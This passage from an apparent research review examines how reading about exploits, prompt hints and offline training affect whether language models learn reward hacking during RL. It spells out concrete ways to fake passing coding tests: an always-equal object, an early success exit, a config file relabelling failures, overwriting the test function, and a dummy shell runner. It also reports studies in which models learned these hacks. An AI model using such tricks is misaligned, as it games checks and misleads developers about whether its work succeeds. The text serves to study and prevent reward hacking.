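Qwen3-4B already tried its exploit occasionally. To find out how reading about an exploit affects a model, researchers need models that almost never try the exploit and a way to control what those models have read. They can control the reading with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which a language model writes thousands of realistic articles, papers and posts that mention chosen facts, and the model under study continues its pretraining on them.

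Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used this method at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They were reproducing an Anthropic experiment with open models. Their documents, about 70,000 in all, described three ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem:

- return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds;
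- end the program with a success code before the tests check anything;
- add a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically, and use it to relabel failed tests as passed.

The experiment had three stages:

1. Each model trained on the documents twice, for a total of about 150 million tokens.
2. It trained on 100,000 ordinary examples of following instructions.
3. It did reinforcement learning on programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. All three exploits worked, and the main reward was for passing the tests.

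Golechha and colleagues used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints are public, so the researchers could add the documents before any instruction training. For GPT-OSS, they added the documents after OpenAI had finished training the models.

The models did learn about the exploits from the documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned each exploit 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for models that had not read the documents. But on coding problems whose prompts didn't describe the exploits, the models that had read the documents hacked very rarely, and the original models never did.

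The results of reinforcement learning depended on the model and on whether the prompt contained hints.

| What the model had read | Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters | GPT-OSS, 20 and 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Hints in the prompt only | Learned in most runs | Learned in most runs |
| Documents and hints | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

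The hints described the three exploits and included a request that the model not use them. The documents and hints were combined because of a configuration mistake.

In the Olmo models, a very low starting rate of hacking was therefore enough for training to amplify it. But Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration in the runs without hints. They had the model write more responses to each problem, which made a rare hack more likely to appear, and raised the upper clipping limit, which let that hack have more effect.

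The mention rates can serve as a rough guide to $k$. Suppose that reading about the exploit raises $k$ from 3% to 27%, that the exploit works every time the model tries it, and that a run draws 100,000 samples. If the model sets out to cheat in one sample per thousand, the expected number of hacks rises from 3 to 27. If it does so in one sample per million, the chance of at least one hack rises from 0.3% to 2.7%. The model has learned the exploit equally well in both cases, but in the second, premise 2 will probably still hold for the whole run.

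That could explain the GPT-OSS models. OpenAI's own training may have left them with little inclination to cheat on this kind of task, and the hints may have supplied that inclination. Their reluctance can't be fixed, though, because GPT-OSS 120b did learn to hack without documents on the more varied tasks of Yudelson and Ivanov, who used a curriculum (a planned sequence of tasks) to encourage exploration. They also mention that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to start hacking without documents or prompts. This report is second-hand, but it suggests that premise 2 can hold for a capable model even when exploits are available.

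The UK experiment does not show that the Olmo models needed the documents, because the comparison models trained with the exploits switched off and could not have learned to hack with or without them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with about 49,000 documents and four other open-weight models, all of which learned to hack without hints. The researchers also removed any mention of the exploits from the instruction-following data to rule it out as another source of knowledge.

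Each ingredient was tested separately on two of these models. With only reinforcement learning or only the documents, the models rarely passed the tests, by hacking or otherwise. This is the clearest evidence that reading can move an exploit into practical support, since the exploit took over only when the model had both read about it and received rewards.

The models also used different exploits after reading the same documents, which described three. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the configuration file.

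### Does it matter how the text presents the exploit?

The documents in the second experiment presented each exploit as misaligned behaviour that developers want to prevent, but the models still learned the exploits. A warning that explains how an exploit works may therefore have much the same effect as a recommendation on whether a model learns it.

In June 2026, a researcher tested this more directly in an informal project. A language model added warnings that the contents were false to the beginning and end of the UK institute's documents. One group of Qwen3-30B-A3B models read the original documents, another read the versions with warnings, and a third read neither. All three groups then went through reinforcement learning on 93 coding problems with faulty tests and no hints in the prompt.

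Models that had read either the original or the negated documents mentioned the exploits much more often than models that had read neither. They also hacked more during reinforcement learning, at similar rates for both versions. The models without documents did not learn to hack. But there were only two runs per group, and the results varied a lot between runs. The models without documents also spent most of their training learning to keep their answers short and correctly formatted, which left less time to find exploits.

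Most of the models that hacked wrote the expected test answers directly into their code instead of using the exploits from the documents, which were harder. The documents may therefore have made cheating in general more likely, not just the cheats they described. In terms of the formula, reading may raise $c$ as well as $k$.

Training on documents that approve of reward hacking also speeds it up. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. During reinforcement learning, the prompt also described the exploits. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than runs with only the prompt descriptions. Jose and Stastny point out that the documents both taught the model about the exploits and presented them favourably,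 so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested documents that discussed how Claude behaves without giving examples of hacking. In one set, Claude always hacks when it can, because hacking is the most efficient way to get reward. In the other, Claude never hacks, and doing what the user wants earns the most reward. They trained several pretrained models on one set or the other and measured the effect on three kinds of behaviour.

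| Behaviour | Model | Before the documents | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking on general tasks | Largest | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about how to get reward | Largest | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Trying to overwrite the test function | Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The rates of reasoning about reward are relevant to Turner's concession. Even before the documents, the two models did so in 0.1% and 0.5% of responses, which would be 100 and 500 times in a run of 100,000 samples. Such thoughts are rare in a pretrained model but well within its practical support.

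Overwriting the test function is the closest of these behaviours to an extreme exploit. Only the model that had read the "always hacks" documents succeeded at it, in 0.03% of cases. At that rate, a run of 100,000 similar samples would contain about 30 successes, each of them rewarded. However, the model also got information from the prompt, which included the grading code with comments explaining its weakness.

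These rates come from models that had received only light reinforcement learning, which rewarded correctly formatted answers. After more realistic training, the models never or almost never tried to overwrite the function. Milder effects, such as agreeing with a user's politics, generally persisted more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Hu, Wright and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning supplies outside examples, while reinforcement learning works with whatever the model already produces. This is an example of premise 1, because on-policy training has little effect on an unwanted tendency that it seldom samples.

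A tendency may still affect later training after it has become rare. In another experiment, supervised fine-tuning reduced reasoning about reward to a low rate in all the models. The models then went through reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All of them hacked more, but those that had read the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

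The researchers describe this as preliminary work. They used far more text on a single topic than pretraining normally includes, placed it all at the end of pretraining, and found that this made the models somewhat less capable. One of the models did not hack more after training on the "always hacks" documents, and the researchers do not know why.

### Prompts that mention the exploit

The model also reads a hint in the prompt, but it does so just before acting. A hint can therefore raise $c$ and $k$ together, which may be why hints worked on the GPT-OSS models when the documents did not. Golechha and colleagues found that detailed descriptions in plain English led to hacking more consistently than example code or vague hints.

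Telling the model not to use the exploit does not undo the effect of describing it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues described the same three exploits in five prompts. One asked the model to hack, another forbade hacking, and the strictest also said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do such things. All four models learned to hack under every prompt. The prohibitions delayed hacking and reduced it slightly, but nearly all the solutions that passed were still hacks. Golechha and colleagues similarly found that Olmo 3 learned to hack fastest when the prompt encouraged hacking and slowest when it did not.

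A prohibition can work better at first if the prompt doesn't explain how to carry out the exploit, but the effect doesn't last. Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded ban partway through training, when their model was already hacking. The rate of hacking fell but soon recovered. A ban makes the exploit less likely, but as long as some samples still contain it, the reward keeps reinforcing it.

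Some developers use *inoculation prompting*, in which they permit hacking in the training prompt and later remove the permission, aiming to stop the model from hacking, or from misbehaving more broadly, once it is gone. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used it in training Claude models. The training responses come from a prompt that makes the exploit common, so they are off-policy for the ordinary prompt, like the reflective attempts in McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiments. The exploit may or may not carry over to the ordinary prompt.

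In *Countdown-Code*, a hint about the exploit in the training prompt mostly did not protect models against reward hacking. Two models hacked nearly 100% of the time when trained with the hint and almost never when trained without it. The hint protected Qwen3-4B only modestly, and the effect varied widely between runs. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also describes the protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as partial. Mentioning an exploit in one prompt can therefore enable the same model to use it under prompts that don't mention it.

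### Exploits that nobody has written about

Nearly all the exploits in these experiments are short, work on many problems, and have been described publicly. Reading about exploits like these has a good chance of bringing them into practical support, at least in models with some tendency to cheat. But no text describes a flaw in a company's private grading program, so the model has to find it or work it out from general knowledge.

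Sometimes it is. Yudelson and Ivanov built a set of tasks with different kinds of tests so that no single exploit would work on all of them. GPT-OSS 120b made every test pass by replacing the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. It had read no synthetic documents about the tasks. It only needed to know how computers report that a command has succeeded, which any model trained on ordinary technical text is likely to know.

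Flaws that require a search are harder to find. In one test environment, a maze, the trained models could have looked through the files, found the reward function and noticed its weakness. They already knew a wide range of exploits and had a strong tendency to use them, but they often did not look. For a flaw like this, premise 2 may hold even in a model that has read about reward hacking and practised it, because the model rarely looks for the flaw. The few times the models found the function, they exploited it. Because this was a test, those successes did not change the models, but in training each one would have earned a reward.

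## Can outside data also keep a policy away from exploits?

Most of the outside data discussed so far made exploits easier to reach. However, developers can inspect fixed data before training on them, which they cannot do with behaviour a policy has yet to produce. If they delete the exploits they find and keep the policy close to the remaining data, the policy should stay away from untested extremes. Outside data would then help keep the exploit outside practical support (premise 2) instead of breaking premise 3.

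### A penalty on untested actions

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed dataset, with no new attempts. Its main danger is the extrapolation error that misled Fujimoto and colleagues' agents. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counter it with a penalty. Write $\mu(a\mid s)$ for how often the data take action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat Q$ for the usual Q-learning target. In each recorded state, the algorithm looks for the $Q$ that minimises

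$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[(Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

The second term is ordinary Q-learning. The first lowers the value of actions that the policy favours and raises the value of actions in the data. The weight $\lambda$ sets its strength, and a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives 1 to 10 as a common range. Setting the slope to zero gives

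$$Q(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\lambda\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\Big).$$

The penalty lowers the estimated value of an action that the policy takes more often than it appears in the data, and leaves the estimate unchanged when the two frequencies match. An action missing from the data has no recorded reward to support its estimate, so the penalty keeps lowering that estimate for as long as the policy might choose the action. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the recorded rewards as an anchor for the actions in the data.

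Suppose that an exploit earns 1, honest work earns 0.6, and the exploit makes up a share $b$ of the data. If the policy keeps shifting towards the action with the higher estimate, it settles where the two estimates are equal, which happens when it chooses the exploit with probability

$$b+\frac{0.4}{\lambda}\,b(1-b).$$

For $b=1.2\%$, the policy chooses the exploit 1.7% of the time with $\lambda=1$ and 49% of the time with $\lambda=0.01$. Without a penalty, it always chooses the exploit. If the data contain no exploit, the probability of choosing it is zero for any positive $\lambda$.

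Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\lambda$, the policy's estimated value is very likely not to exceed its true value. The basic proof assumes that the data include every action in each recorded state, an assumption that fails for an untested exploit. More importantly, "true value" here is measured by the proxy reward that the environment gives, so a high estimate for a recorded exploit is correct. The method therefore protects a policy from rewards that its network wrongly predicts, but not from rewards that a flawed scoring program actually gives.

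### Pessimism's Paradox

For language models, the usual way to be conservative is to penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the model trains on pairs of responses, $y_w$ and $y_l$, of which a judge preferred the first. The loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big),$$

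where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With a larger $\beta$, the policy can fit the preferences with smaller changes in probability, so it stays closer to the reference.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes later online training safer. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, using a public collection of rated answers, and then trained each copy by reinforcement learning on school maths problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, trained on the same kind of preference data to predict which answer a judge would prefer. The true reward was the share of correct answers.

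They measure damage by dividing proxy reward and true reward each by its value at the start of online training, then adding up the gap between the two over the run, counting only the moments when it is positive. The middle column of the table below follows from the DPO formula.

| $\beta$ | Change in the ratio $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ that fits a 90% preference | Damage during online training |
|---|---|---|
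| 0.310 | 1,200-fold | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 9-fold | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 2.5-fold | 145.8 |

So the most conservative copy did worst. Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training concentrates the policy on a narrow set of answers. The reward models disagree more about these answers, so their average is less reliable, and online training soon finds answers that it scores too highly.

The evidence for this is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report the trend as significant at the 5% level, but the results have no error bars, and three settings will fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six. The penalty during online training also grew stronger with $\beta$, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline training.

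The damage measure may also be faulty. The gap was negative for most of training, which by definition means that the true reward had grown more than the proxy. At the lowest $\beta$, it fell to about minus three million. Dividing an accuracy of 36% by the tiny constant that the formula adds to avoid division by zero gives roughly that number, and this would happen if the first test had contained no correct answers. The gap would then be hugely negative whenever the model got anything right, and the copy would seem almost undamaged whatever its proxy reward did.

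The measurements do not support the mechanism very well either. Before online training, the three copies had almost equal output entropy, 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative copy's output became slightly more varied during online training. The appendix also proves that entropy rises with $\beta$, which contradicts the main text. It is still plausible that a narrow starting policy explores badly, since fine-tuning on stored solutions hurt later exploration in the PrefixRL experiments.

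Other work favours more selective caution. According to *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025), DPO and REINFORCE avoided reward hacking only with a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy, and such penalties often hold back learning. Methods that are pessimistic about the preferences themselves avoided hacking without a strong penalty. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) reports that another pessimistic offline method beat DPO by up to 13 points on an instruction-following benchmark.

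### Do online and offline preference training end in the same place?

If offline training is safer because it never tries anything new, it should end at a different policy from online training on the same preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions, it does not. The online method fits a reward model $r$ to the preferences, assuming that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$. It then trains a policy to maximise this reward plus a bonus for varied output. The best such policy writes each response with a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so

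$$\log\pi(y_1)-\log\pi(y_2)=r(y_1)-r(y_2).$$

The policy's log-probabilities therefore predict the judge's preferences exactly as the reward model does. Offline training fits those log-probabilities to the preferences directly, and so it arrives at the same policies. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Both methods find the exact optimum.
- The reward models can express the same functions as the policies' log-probabilities, and no others.
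- Either there is no reference policy, or the network can represent the policies that would fit the preferences best if it had no limits.

The result holds no matter how few responses the preference data cover. Under these assumptions, online sampling cannot lead a policy to any exploit that offline training cannot, and both methods pick up the same errors from the data.

In practice, online training did better than offline training in the tests in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Both methods used the same loss, starting model and number of training steps, and differed only in where the responses came from. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the offline policy won 49.7% of comparisons and the online policy 56.1%. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%.

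Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had found a similar gap at Google DeepMind in experiments designed to show over-optimisation. They trained policies of 770 million parameters and used the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The online policies learned from a proxy preference model the same size as the policies, and the offline policies learned directly from the labelled pairs. On all four datasets, both kinds of policy improved and then got worse as their KL divergence from the starting point grew. The online policies reached a higher peak and were generally better at the same KL divergence.

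Online training uses more varied responses than offline training, but on most datasets this doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between them. Tang and colleagues saved every response from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result, which gave it the same coverage. The gap hardly changed on three of the four datasets, though on the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons, the offline policy came much closer to the online result. Data from a strong, fully trained online policy did not close the gap either. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data need to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily the current one itself.

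Their more relevant finding for exploits is that offline training made even the preferred responses less likely than they were at the start, although the policy got better at telling them from rejected ones. The DPO formula allows this because it depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not on their total. When both become less likely, the freed probability goes to responses outside the pair, which perhaps nobody has inspected. Offline preference training can therefore move a policy towards untested behaviour without sampling any of it.

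An offline method also cannot easily detect this movement. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that computing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ requires samples from the current policy, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ needs only samples from the reference. An offline method has only reference samples, so it can measure whether the policy still produces the old responses but not which new ones the policy has started to produce.

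Later experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also counted against explanations based on wider data or better regularisation. The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to judge from limited data, and online training is then restricted to policies that do well by that simple standard. As this predicts, online training's advantage almost disappeared for two-word summaries, where the win rates were 21.9% and 23.2%. These studies all used small models and mostly short texts, and they measured general quality rather than the discovery of particular exploits, but they do show that offline training also over-optimises.

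### Filtering with the wrong score

The other safeguard is to filter exploits out of the data, and its success depends on how the filter recognises them. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), filtering has reduced reward hacking in language models, but the filters it describes for preference data rank examples by the learned reward model's scores. Such a filter can remove doubtful examples, but it keeps any shortcut that the reward model scores highly. Similarly, a filter based on passing tests keeps hacks that pass them, which is how the hacks in *Countdown-Code* stayed in the warm-start data.

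Filtering on the true reward worked there because the answers were easy to check, but a less exact filter may not be enough. A filter that caught 95% of the roughly 190 hacks in those data would have left about ten, or 0.06% of the examples. A student that hacked at that rate would produce about 16 hacks in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, each earning full reward.

An exact check can be worth the effort because fixed data need it only once. *Countdown-Code* recommends checking the data beforehand where possible, and otherwise penalising detected tampering throughout reinforcement learning. The penalty also reduced the share of hacks among passing solutions on other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode programming problems.

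If developers know about a loophole, they can check each response by closing it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels a response as a hack if it earns the proxy reward with the loophole open and fails with it closed. For example, if the prompt leaks the answer, the test replaces the leaked answer with a wrong one and checks whether the model still succeeds. The test needs a list of loopholes, so it cannot catch an exploit that nobody has thought of.

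Even perfect labels may not be enough, because they only catch behaviour that fits their definition of a hack. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-4B hard coding problems with a test function that it could overwrite, and all ten unprotected runs learned to hack. When the researchers used exact labels to remove every labelled hack from the training data, four of the ten runs still learned to hack.

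This happened because a response counted as a hack only if it overwrote the function and its solution was also wrong. Responses that overwrote the function but solved the problem stayed in the data with full reward, as did failed attempts at the hack. Training on these made overwriting more common. Wong and colleagues were screening the policy's own samples, but a filter on outside data could miss the same kinds of responses. The words "or behaviour like it" in premise 1 apply here too, since removing an exploit does little good if similar behaviour stays in the data.

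Opryshko and colleagues tried a very strict filter that discarded every transition whose reward differed much from their model's prediction. It removed useful experience along with the exploits, and the agent did not reach the best performance.

Developers of large models now combine several methods. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which trains a model for command-line work, deletes files and version histories that could reveal solutions, restricts network access while the model works, and excludes confirmed hacks from training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its model, describes coding agents that looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. Xiaomi turned such cases into corrected examples and added them to an intermediate stage of training before reinforcement learning. It also screened its environments adversarially and found many exploits that had not appeared in training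 and that its existing clean-up did not cover.

The corrected examples may teach models the exploits they are meant to prevent, because they keep the original error recognisable. In the experiments with synthetic documents, text that condemned an exploit taught models how to use it. It would take an experiment to find out whether examples that show an exploit and then reject it have the same effect.

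### What decides the direction

A policy is unlikely to adopt an exploit missing from its training data if developers train only on inspected data, effectively penalise behaviour the data don't support, and do no on-policy training afterwards. If they follow with on-policy reinforcement learning, the policy can find exploits in its own samples, as two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* did without any warm start.

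Clean data can still help at that stage by making correct solutions more common. Suppose an exploit and a correct solution both earn a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and the policy succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts. The exploit's advantage over the average reward is then $1-s$, which is 0.95 for a policy that solves 5% of its problems and 0.22 for one that solves 78%. The exploit still gains probability when the policy samples it, but more slowly.

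The choice of problems has a similar effect. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, only 60% of unprotected runs learned to hack when the training set included easier problems. But *SimHack* reports that moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. When *SimHack*'s method chose the prompts and their order, hacking began 96.6% later.

Outside data make a policy more likely to find exploits if they contain an exploit that it would rarely have sampled, or a closely related habit. Even data with no exploits can do this when a policy restarts from points in them. For example, the recording of the engineer who only looked at the timer's file would pass every filter described here.
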